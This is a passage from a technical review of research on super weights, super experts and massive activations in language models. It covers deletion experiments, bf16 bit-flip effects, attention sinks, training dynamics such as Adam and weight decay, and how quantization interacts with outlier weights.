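| Llama-3-8B | 3 | coordinates credited to Yu and colleagues | 7.44 → ∞ | 80.8 → 25.1 |
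| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | magnitude | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3 → 82.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | magnitude | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5 → 74.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | magnitude | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3 → 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | magnitude | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8 → 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | magnitude | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9 → 85.8 |

The first five results confirm the original finding. OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy on ARC-Easy, where guessing gives about 25 percent, even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. Subramanian and colleagues note that a model can still pick the most likely of four fixed answers after it has lost the ability to generate text. They also zeroed only two of the four super weights in the directory, which may have preserved more of the model's ability.

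The origin of the Llama-3-8B coordinates is unclear, because neither the directory above nor the index in *The Super Weight*, Apple's page about the research, includes that model. The result is evidence regardless of who identified the weights, because deleting all three reduced the model to guessing. It doesn't show whether deleting any one of them would have been enough.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models, but the other five results cannot support this. They rely on ranking weights by magnitude, which leaves out the very large input that makes a super weight critical. Qwen2.5-1.5B has larger top weights than OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83), and deleting them had no effect. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the spike method may find critical weights that a magnitude ranking misses.

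Ranking weights by magnitude appears to have missed important weights in at least one of the five models. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-3.2-1B for spikes and found four weights in layer 1, all multiplying the same intermediate value, number 1417. They deleted all four and asked the model to solve 3x + 7 = 25. The original model answered correctly, as did a copy with randomly chosen weights deleted, but the copy without the four weights repeated meaningless fragments. This example used one prompt and deleted the four weights together, so it doesn't establish how much each one matters, but it does show that Llama-3.2-1B depends on a handful of weights that the magnitude ranking failed to find. We won't know whether the ranking missed such weights in the other four models until someone runs the spike search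 on them.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-and-text model built on Llama 2 7B, the same team independently found a critical weight at the position Yu and colleagues' directory lists for Llama 2 7B (layer 1, row 2533, column 7890). Su and colleagues also found a second weight in the same column that the directory doesn't list for Llama 2, so the number of super weights identified in a model may depend on who does the search and when they stop.

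### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one large one. A router chooses a few experts for each token. Since most experts are inactive for most tokens, such a model might depend less on any single part.

Su and colleagues found that these models nevertheless depend heavily on a few experts, which they call super experts. They recorded the largest output that each expert's down projection produced on a sample of text. An expert counts as a super expert if it meets three conditions:

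- its largest output is above the 99.5th percentile of all experts in the model
- its largest output is more than a tenth of the highest value in the model
- it is in a layer where massive activations form.

Three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B met these conditions. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, while the next highest in the model was 63.5. The same three stood out on English, Chinese, mathematical, legal and medical texts, and in four versions of the model from different stages of training. Although the model uses only a few experts at a time, it can depend on the same three for every text because the router gives them very high scores on the first token, whatever the text is about.

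Su and colleagues then compared the effect of skipping the models' super experts with that of skipping the same number of random experts. They used nine general benchmarks for models in ordinary mode, and five harder tests of science, mathematics and programming for models that reason at length before answering.

| Model | Super experts | Average score, original | Super experts skipped | Random experts skipped | Perplexity, original → super experts skipped |
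|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary mode | 3 of 6,144 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 of 6,144 | 69.37 | 4.02 | 69.33 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.30 | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 | 3.33 → 5.18 |

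In DeepSeek-R1, perplexity badly understated the damage. It rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, while the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 97.6 to 4.0 percent, and its scores on two recent sets of AIME competition problems fell to zero. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token of a correct text, but to solve a problem the model has to continue from its own output, so early errors can make the rest wrong. The damaged model kept repeating itself until it reached the length limit. A developer who checked online updates only by their effect on perplexity could miss this kind of failure.

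An expert can produce very large outputs without being critical. Some experts in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B also do so, but skipping three of them raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. They come too late in the model to contribute to the massive activations that later layers depend on.

### From critical experts to critical weights

Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 4.7 million weights, so skipping three experts removes far more than three weights. Su and colleagues therefore applied the spike search inside the three super experts and found one weight in each. All three weights write to coordinate 940 of the residual stream. After they deleted these weights, the model began to solve the same simple equation, then repeated "Wait, no, that's not" over and over.

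Wesel, writing on the blog of the AI company Ceramic, separately found critical weights in the same three experts of Qwen3. He used code from Yu and colleagues, which he adapted to record every expert. One prompt was not always enough in his tests, because some spikes appeared only with the demonstration prompt from the original code and vanished when he averaged over 100 prompts on varied subjects.

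Wesel tested four mixture-of-experts models. All had spikes that pointed to candidate weights, but only Qwen3 stopped writing coherently when he deleted them. He suggests that Qwen3's training may explain the difference. Developers usually add a penalty that spreads the work across experts. In Qwen3 this penalty applies to the average over a whole training batch, while in the other three models it applies to each small part of a batch. Qwen3's experts could therefore specialise more, and the model may have come to rely on some of them. Wesel did not test this explanation because that would have required expensive training runs.

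Wesel's negative results are less conclusive than the title of his post suggests. In his experience, deleting the candidate weights left spikes in either the input or the output of a down projection, but no longer in both. The method then finds no more candidates, although the model still produces large values. Wesel suspects that these values may originate outside the down projection. He also deleted only individual weights, and a model can depend on an expert as a whole without depending on any one of its weights.

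The two studies disagree about what the Qwen3 weights do. Su and colleagues trained a tool for interpreting activations on Llama-3.2-1B and linked that model's critical weights to the token that marks the end of a text. They concluded that a model without such weights no longer recognises where to stop. Wesel saw the reverse in Qwen3, where the damaged model often ended its reply at once at ordinary sampling settings, and the probability of the end token rose by 16 percent. He obtained his examples of gibberish at a much higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. The difference might come from the prompts or the sampling settings, but neither study tested this.

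Benchmarks can hide the damage here too. Wesel gave the models 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters. Qwen3 still scored above chance without its super weights, even though its written replies made no sense.

All the models in these deletion tests date from 2025 or earlier, and no published test appears to cover the open models released in 2026. No one has publicly examined closed frontier models, and outsiders cannot test them because the test requires access to the weights.

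### When a memory fault enlarges a weight

Deleting a weight can do serious harm only if the model depends on that weight, but enlarging almost any weight enough can disrupt the model. A fault in computer memory can enlarge a weight that much in one step, which an ordinary update would not do.

Many models store their weights in bf16, which uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. For ordinary values, the stored number is

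±2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

where E is the number in the exponent bits and F the number in the fraction bits. A weight of 0.01 has E = 120, or 01111000 in binary. If a random fault flips one of its 16 bits, the outcome depends almost entirely on which bit it is:

| Bit that flips | New value of a weight of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.01 |
| Highest fraction bit | about 0.014 |
| Exponent bit worth 1 | 0.02 |
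| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.16 |
| Exponent bit worth 8 | about 0.00004 |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | about 5 × 10⁻²² |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | about 3 × 10³⁶ |

Flipping the bit worth 8 or 64 practically deletes the weight, which would matter for a super weight and for few others. Flipping the bit worth 128 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. The same can happen to any weight with a magnitude below 2, because its highest exponent bit is always zero. (If the magnitude is between 1 and 2, the result is infinity or an invalid number.)

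Suppose this happens to an ordinary down-projection weight whose input is 0.1. The block then adds about 3 × 10³⁵ to one coordinate of the residual stream. RMSNorm squares that value, and the result exceeds the largest number that the usual 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The divisor becomes infinite, so every coordinate of the normalised copy becomes zero. All later blocks receive only zeros. In a model without bias terms, such as Llama-7B, the final scores are also zero, so every token in the vocabulary gets the same probability regardless of the input text.

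A random bit flip is far more likely to enlarge an ordinary weight than to delete a super weight. A model with seven billion weights in bf16 has 112 billion bits. One in sixteen is the highest exponent bit of a weight, and flipping that bit greatly enlarges an ordinary weight, while only 16 bits belong to any given super weight. The chance that a random flip hits that super weight is therefore one in seven billion. Some enlarged weights affect only certain texts, however. A weight in the input embedding of a rare token, for example, has no effect until that token appears.

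The number format limits how much a flipped bit can enlarge a weight. The fp16 format has only five exponent bits, so flipping the highest one multiplies a weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and with an input of 0.1 it adds about 66 to its coordinate. This is similar in magnitude to the outlier values that Dettmers and colleagues measured, so the flip could seriously harm the model without making it collapse. A weight stored as an 8-bit integer can't leave the range of its grid, but a fault in the grid's scaling factor would change many weights at once.

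Memory in data centres usually corrects single flipped bits before a program reads them, which makes such faults rarer. A limit of ε on online updates does not protect against the remaining faults, because it restricts only what the learning algorithm writes. But if the developer keeps a reference copy of the weights to enforce a limit on total drift, comparing the stored weights with that copy would reveal the fault, because the enlarged weight would be far outside its permitted interval.

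## How massive activations work and why training creates them

Llama-7B's super weight acts largely by producing a massive activation in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and a working definition. An activation is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer.

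| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | the first token, and the first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | the first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | the first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

For a short prompt, a layer of Llama 2 7B outputs about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are massive. The coordinates of massive activations match the directory of super weights, which lists a weight that writes to coordinate 2533 in Llama 2 7B and one that writes to coordinate 4743 in Llama 2 13B.

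Massive activations differ from outlier dimensions, which have large values at many tokens. Using the criterion from *LLM.int8()*, Sun, Chen and colleagues counted 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none coincided with a massive activation. The criterion requires large values at 6 percent or more of positions, so a massive activation that appears at only one or two of 4,096 tokens can't meet it.

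### How one block produces a massive activation

Massive activations appear suddenly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to a single layer, while *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one or two early feed-forward blocks, depending on the model. The block is in the second of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B and the seventh of 36 in Qwen3-8B.

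For tokens that acquire massive activations, the Swish function in the gated block leaves the numbers from the gate projection almost unchanged. Coordinate k of the block's output is then approximately

yₖ ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ (aᵢ·x)(bᵢ·x)

Here x is the normalised input, aᵢ and bᵢ are the gate and up weights for intermediate value i, and Dₖᵢ is the down-projection weight that connects this value to coordinate k. For the coordinates that become massive, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a few unusually large weights Dₖᵢ, and the vectors aᵢ and bᵢ that go with them are nearly parallel. An input that points in their common direction makes both factors large at once, so the output grows like a square:

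yₖ ≈ λₖ (s·x)² = λₖ n cos²θ

Here s is the unit vector in this trigger direction, θ is the angle between s and x, n is the number of coordinates, and λₖ is the strength of the effect on coordinate k. (The paper prints the last expression without the squares.) Doubling cos θ quadruples the output.

A super weight is one of the weights Dₖᵢ. If its term dominates the sum, raising the weight by 1 percent raises the massive activation by about 1 percent. The gate and up weights also matter, because an update that raises both factors by 10 percent raises their product by 21 percent.

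All the massive coordinates of a model share nearly the same trigger direction, which explains why they appear together and in almost fixed proportions. The super weights of Phi-3 mini fit this explanation well. Three of them all multiply intermediate value 808 in layer 2 and write to coordinates 525, 1113 and 1693. The other three all multiply intermediate value 2723 in layer 4 and write to the same coordinates.

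Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that massive activations appear when a single coordinate of the block's input is high enough or, in some models, low enough. The position of this coordinate is fixed for each model. The block's output then approaches a mixture of a few columns of the down projection, which already have extreme entries at the coordinates where massive activations appear. If this holds generally, the trigger direction lies close to one axis of the residual stream, and the model depends on a particular input coordinate as well as on the super weight.

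Massive activations also form without gated blocks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the feed-forward design. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with an older, ungated block. When they replaced the feed-forward blocks with single linear layers or with more attention, large values still built up gradually over several layers, but only to 688 and 637, respectively.

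After a block adds a massive activation to the residual stream, most later blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller at the same coordinates, so the activation barely changes. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in layer 31 of 32.

This cancellation could explain why Su and colleagues were able to skip three experts with very large outputs in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with almost no harm. If those outputs cancel massive activations, skipping them leaves the massive activations in place, but no later attention block uses them.

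### Why it is usually the first token

Almost any token acquires massive activations when it is the first token in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every entry in seven models' vocabularies in that position and found that between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of them acquired massive activations. The same tokens rarely did in later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose starting vectors had barely changed during training.

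The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself. Its attention block then reduces to the same linear map for every prompt, and this map turns the token's vector towards the trigger direction.

Full stops and line breaks can reach the same state in a different way. Their starting vectors line up with the gains of the normalisation step, which makes their normalised vectors unusually large. Many attention heads (the parallel units in an attention block) then direct most of the token's attention back to itself, so the token is processed much like a first token.

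### From an enormous value to an attention sink

RMSNorm limits the size of the values that a massive activation passes to the next block. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest values at the first token averaged 2,557 and −1,507 over 100 texts. Across the vector's 4,096 coordinates, these give a root mean square of about 46. Leaving aside the learned gains, normalisation turns the two values into 55.1 and −32.5 and shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 to 0.004. The normalised vector therefore retains almost no information about the word at that position, and it is nearly the same for all tokens with massive activations.

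Small and large changes to a massive activation therefore have very different effects. Lowering only the larger of the two values by 5 percent turns the normalised vector by 1.3 degrees. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight in Llama-7B, the massive activation fell by 75 percent, and lowering the larger value by that percentage turns the vector by more than 36 degrees. If both values fell by the same percentage, the vector would hardly turn, because normalisation removes any common factor.

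A nearly constant vector gives each attention head a nearly constant key. In some heads, the queries of most tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so the token with the massive activations becomes an attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the scores between ordinary tokens were often negative, while the scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a modest gap can concentrate most of the attention on the sink. If 100 ordinary tokens each have a score of −5 and the sink has a score of 1, the sink receives 80 percent of the attention.

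The sink's value vector is also almost constant, so the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as hidden bias terms, fixed numbers that a model adds regardless of its input. Llama models have no explicit biases in their attention blocks.

### Removing, fixing and restoring the activation

If massive activations act as biases, a model should depend on their presence but not on their small variations from text to text. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the values once, in the layer where they first appear. The table shows accuracy averaged over five benchmarks.

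| Change | Llama 2 7B, WikiText perplexity | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 13B, WikiText perplexity | Llama 2 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Fixing the massive activations at their averages did no measurable damage either, which gives a rough idea of how much they can change safely. The largest one in Llama 2 7B has a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5 percent of its average, so fixing it typically moved it by several percent. A small change to a super weight might be similarly harmless, but it would shift the activation in the same direction on every text, which this experiment did not test.

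The massive activation doesn't account for everything a super weight does. Yu and colleagues deleted the one in Llama-7B and then put the massive activation back at its original value:

| Llama-7B | Original | Super weight deleted | Deleted, activation restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 70.11 | 35.14 | 50.09 |
| LAMBADA accuracy (%) | 73.51 | 0.52 | 12.79 |
| Perplexity on C4 | 7.08 | 763.65 | 476.23 |
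| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | 5.67 | 1,211.11 | 720.57 |

The paper's text gives the restored average as 49.94 and concludes that restoration recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high. On two of the seven benchmarks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the restored model's scores match the original's to the second decimal, which is either an unlikely coincidence or a copying error. On the other five, restoration recovered about 31 percent. Measured by the loss on either text collection, it recovered only about 10 percent.

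The two experiments suggest that the super weight works in at least two ways. Removing massive activations alone makes Llama 2 models collapse, but restoring one isn't enough to repair Llama-7B. The most likely reason is that the super weight also affects all the other tokens, and restoring a single value doesn't bring back that effect.

Some models rely on several coordinates to direct attention to the first token. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, examined Pythia-410m, an open model released with checkpoints from throughout its training. At step 16,000 of 143,000, removing any one of the model's three main sink coordinates lowered the average attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

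### Do super weights cause attention sinks?

Researchers disagree about whether super weights are connected to attention sinks. According to Wesel, Yu and colleagues consider the two unrelated, while Su and colleagues hold that super experts create attention sinks. Wesel found that deleting Qwen3's super weights reduced the attention on the first token, which supports a connection in at least that model. He suspects that the connection depends on the architecture.

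A finished model may rely on massive activations for its attention sinks even if a different design would produce sinks without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether other designs do so by changing one part of their 7-billion-parameter model at a time and training each version from scratch. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
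|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation at the end of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate for each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Input-dependent gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One input-dependent gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
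| Fixed gate for each attention head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so one large value can't shrink the others. The model with DynamicTanh had more sinks than the original, even though its largest activation was only 153. Sinks therefore don't require massive activations, which are one way to create sinks in models that normalise the whole vector before each block, as most current models do.

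*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also questions whether massive activations are the main cause of sinks. It proposes that massive activations and sinks both limit how much attention mixes information between tokens.

### Attention with nowhere to go

The most common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax makes the shares in an attention head add up to one, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. The first token can serve this purpose because every later token can attend to it, and if its value vector is nearly constant, attending to it changes little. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* likewise traces outliers in weights, activations and attention to softmax.

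Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this idea by giving a small GPT-2 model another place to put its attention. Each head received one extra key k′ and one extra value v′, which training could adjust but which did not depend on the text. The output of a head became

share₁·v₁ + … + shareₜ·vₜ + share′·v′

where all the shares, including share′, add up to one. The model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. In a third model, they put an extra token at the start of each text instead, and massive activations still formed.

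Massive activations also appear in image models. Some of these models have register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the picture. In the largest such model that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, massive activations appeared only in one register. Fixing all the registers at their average values left accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, at 87.0 percent.

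The gates in the table above provide stronger evidence at a larger scale. An input-dependent gate multiplies a head's output by a factor that the model computes from the current token, so the head can reduce its contribution without a sink. With this gate, both sinks and massive activations largely disappeared. A fixed gate, which can't respond to the text, left most of the sinks in place.

The need for a sink doesn't fully explain massive activations, though. Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, so the model was never trained to predict from short contexts. The sink ratio fell from 46 to 13 percent, and they conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words. But the largest activation rose tenfold, to 38,470. If massive activations existed only to create sinks, they should have shrunk as well.

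### Damped gradients at the sink

A second explanation concerns the backward pass of training, in which gradients flow from each prediction back to the tokens that influenced it. A token that many later tokens attend to receives gradients from all of them. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) found that gradients concentrate most strongly at the first token, mainly through its keys and values, especially the values.

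A massive activation dampens this flow. For RMSNorm, the size of the gradient before and after the normalisation step obeys

‖gradient with respect to x‖ ≤ largest gain × ‖gradient with respect to the normalised vector‖ / RMS(x)

If the token's RMS is 100 times larger, the bound is 100 times lower. In the forward pass, normalisation removes most of the difference in size, so training can enlarge the vector with little effect on the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues tested the idea by weakening the gradient through the values. McClendon and colleagues report that this suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

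McClendon and colleagues checked the formula in a model with 51 million parameters by removing its large coordinates one at a time. The gradient times the RMS stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, and removing the largest coordinate gave 0.94. The damping therefore depends on the size of the whole vector rather than on one coordinate. The damping doesn't explain why massive activations stop growing, because the formula contains no penalty for a larger RMS.

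A super weight's input is enormous at the sink token, but the massive activation there dampens the effect of small changes to the weight by reducing the slope of the loss with respect to the output coordinate. Judging the weight's sensitivity from its input alone would therefore overstate the effect of a small change at that token. This damping doesn't apply at other tokens, where there is no massive activation.

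### Why the values fall on single coordinates

Neither explanation accounts for why the large values appear in individual coordinates. A transformer's design is nearly symmetric under rotation, so training could just as well have spread the same vector over thousands of coordinates.

According to McClendon and colleagues, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) ruled out LayerNorm and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes and attributed the effect to the Adam optimizer. Adam divides a weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. A weight whose gradient is always 0.0001 therefore moves about as far in each step as one whose gradient is always 1. Because Adam applies this scaling to each weight separately, it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

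Measurements in Pythia-410m support a role for Adam. McClendon and colleagues compared how fast gradients grow the weights that write to the large coordinates with how fast weight decay shrinks them. The raw gradient would make these weights grow at a relative rate of about 0.0001, while weight decay shrinks them at a rate of 0.01, so without Adam's scaling they would shrink. With Adam's scaling, which the team approximated from gradients on WikiText-2, the growth rate exceeded the decay rate for the large coordinates but was near zero for random coordinates.

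This scaling helps a group of large coordinates persist, but it doesn't determine which ones persist. Some coordinates that later collapsed had forces similar to those of the coordinates that stayed large, and McClendon and colleagues found no measurement that could distinguish the two in advance.

### Random coordinates, early decisions and weight decay

Which coordinates become massive is largely a matter of chance. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed share none of their three largest sink coordinates:

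| Version of Pythia-410m | Three largest sink coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

A directory of super weights is therefore valid only for the training run that produced the model, so a developer who retrains the same design has to search again.

Which coordinates end up largest is settled early in training. In the default version, the final top three had been the three largest since about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their lead kept growing long afterwards. Between step 16,000 and the end of training, their share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55 to 99 percent, mostly because other large coordinates shrank.

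The weights show a similar pattern of a few outliers and a stable majority. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) compared the distribution of weight magnitudes in 12 models with the distribution expected at random initialisation, leaving out the largest and smallest 10 percent in each matrix. The typical shape parameter for feed-forward matrices was between 1.186 and 1.204, close to the starting value of about 1.20, while isolated weights moved far into the extreme tail.

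Massive activations usually grow to a peak during training and then decline somewhat. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay controls much of this cycle. They resumed training their 51-million-parameter model from a checkpoint near the peak. Without weight decay, the median activation at the sink kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent when the learning rate fell on its usual schedule.

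They also trained with four decay settings from 0.05 to 0.4 and found that the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to the decay coefficient λ to the power −1/2. Quadrupling the decay would then halve the peak. A simple balance produces this relationship. Suppose that the push from Adam weakens as the activation m grows, in proportion to c/m for some constant c, and that the pull of weight decay is proportional to λm. Growth stops when the two are equal:

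c/m = λm, so m = √(c/λ)

The derivation is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the team inferred the 1/m form from the measured exponent instead of measuring it independently. The balance also describes only the rise and the peak. McClendon and colleagues don't know why, during the decline at a decay of 0.1, the weights that write to the massive coordinate kept growing, from a combined size of 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation they produced shrank.

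The effects in larger experiments went in the same direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and perplexity from 10.1 to 10.4. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion lowered the largest activation to 1,848, but sinks became more common.

Training can also rebuild a massive activation after someone removes it. McClendon and colleagues zeroed all the weights that write to the largest coordinate of their small model. When they resumed training for 200 to 300 steps, the coordinate began to grow back. When they instead doubled these weights during the phase of decline, further training removed 73 percent of the resulting increase in the token's RMS. If an online update disturbs a massive activation, later updates might therefore correct it, but the experiment used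 the original kind of training data and a far smaller model than those with known super weights.

### Models trained to avoid outliers

Good performance doesn't require massive activations. In the 7-billion-parameter experiments, extra normalisation, DynamicTanh and gates for each head or channel each reduced the largest activation by at least 86 percent, and perplexity stayed the same or improved slightly. The learned keys and values in GPT-2 also didn't measurably harm performance, though Sun, Chen and colleagues tested them only in that small model.

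Changing the optimiser is another option. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens. McClendon and colleagues report that they replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring individual coordinates, and that the model did not develop the usual activation outliers.

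Extra normalisation doesn't always limit massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that massive activations in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded the largest number fp16 can represent, about 65,500, which produced infinite values and invalid gradients. Developers traced the problem to successive normalisation steps, and found that the step at a block's output produced the excessive values. A normalisation step limits its output only if its learned gains stay moderate.

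Restoring the massive activation in Llama-7B repaired less than half of the damage from deleting a single weight, so a model trained without massive activations may still depend on single weights to some extent. The experiments with gates, normalisation and learned biases measured performance, sinks and activation sizes, but not the effect of deleting individual weights.

The closest evidence comes from Moonlight, one of the three mixture-of-experts models that still wrote coherently after Wesel deleted their candidate weights. Its developers trained it with Muon, an optimiser that typically produces fewer outlier activations than Adam, and Wesel suggests that this may partly explain the result. But the other two models also still wrote coherently, so we can't tell how much of Moonlight's result is due to the optimiser and how much to the mixture-of-experts design.

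## What quantization reveals about sensitive weights

Deleting a large weight changes it far more than a single online update could under a small limit ε. Quantization gives better evidence about small changes because it moves almost all of a model's weights slightly at once, and researchers have measured the effect on many models. Compression research has also produced several ways to rank weights by sensitivity, because developers want to know which weights need more careful treatment.

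### Round-to-nearest as a uniform bound

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides each weight matrix into blocks. Each block has its own grid of evenly spaced values, running from its smallest weight to its largest, and every weight moves to the nearest grid point. With N bits per weight there are 2ᴺ grid points, so the step between neighbouring points is

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᴺ − 1)

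(Yu and colleagues print the divisor as 2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1, which would leave half of the grid points unused.)

Round-to-nearest moves no weight by more than Δ/2, so it obeys a uniform bound within each block, with ε = Δ/2. The value of ε differs from block to block. At 4 bits, it is one thirtieth of the block's range.

Suppose the weights in a block lie between −0.05 and 0.05. At 4 bits, the grid points are about 0.0067 apart, so rounding moves no weight by more than about 0.0033. Adding one weight of 0.83 widens the range from 0.1 to 0.88 and raises the largest possible rounding error to about 0.029 for the whole block. The original weights now round to only three values (−0.05, about 0.009 and about 0.067), and 12 of the 16 grid points are unused.

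Models often tolerate such errors well. Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026) report in *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* that round-to-nearest quantization with groups of 128 weights raised the loss of Llama-2-7B by 0.055, increasing perplexity by about 5.7 percent. In *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026) quantized up to seven consecutive middle and late layers of GPT-J to 4 bits and found no visible rise in perplexity.

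These results describe typical changes, not worst-case ones. A rounding error depends on where a weight lies between two grid points, so errors in different weights partly cancel. Suppose a linear unit has 4,096 inputs, all of magnitude x. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, they typically shift the output by about 37·ε·x. An update that moved every weight by ε in the most harmful direction would shift the output by 4,096·ε·x, about 110 times as much. Online updates follow a gradient, which partly coordinates the changes, so they may damage a model that tolerates rounding errors of the same size.

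Round-to-nearest also reveals little about super weights themselves. The grid runs from the block's smallest weight to its largest, so those two weights don't change. In the example, the weight of 0.83 keeps its exact value, and all the rounding error is in other weights in the block.

### An outlier's effect on its neighbours

Rounding can therefore do harm in two ways. It can move a weight to which the model is sensitive, or an outlier can coarsen the grid for every other weight in its block, whether or not the model depends on the outlier. Smaller blocks limit the second kind of harm, because fewer weights share a grid with any outlier. Yu and colleagues rounded three Llama models to 4 bits with two block sizes and measured average accuracy on their seven benchmarks:

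| Model | Unrounded | Blocks of 8 × 8 | Blocks of 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 70.12 | 69.59 | 66.19 |
| Llama 13B | 72.39 | 72.09 | 71.86 |
| Llama 30B | 75.27 | 74.93 | 73.88 |

Small blocks take more memory, since each one needs its own stored scale. Yu and colleagues tried to keep large blocks accurate by clipping outliers to a threshold before rounding, then restoring the super weight to its original value. Clipping moves an outlier much further than rounding would. If the threshold in the example is 0.05, the outlier moves by 0.78, but the largest error for the other weights falls back from 0.029 to 0.0033. The smaller error is worth the clipping for most outliers, because the model barely depends on them, but leaving a super weight clipped would ruin the model.

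With this method, accuracy fell less as the blocks grew. The size of the gain is hard to judge because the paper only plots it, and describes it as noticeable in the text but slight in the caption. The method also uses some data. One prompt is enough to find the super weight, but the team chose the clipping threshold using 500 passages from WikiText-2.

Outliers cause the same problem when activations are rounded. A massive activation makes the rounding grid coarser for all the other values at its token. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues used 8-bit weights and activations, but replaced the massive activation with the median before rounding and restored its original value afterward. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2, and the last column gives the share of the perplexity increase that this correction removed.

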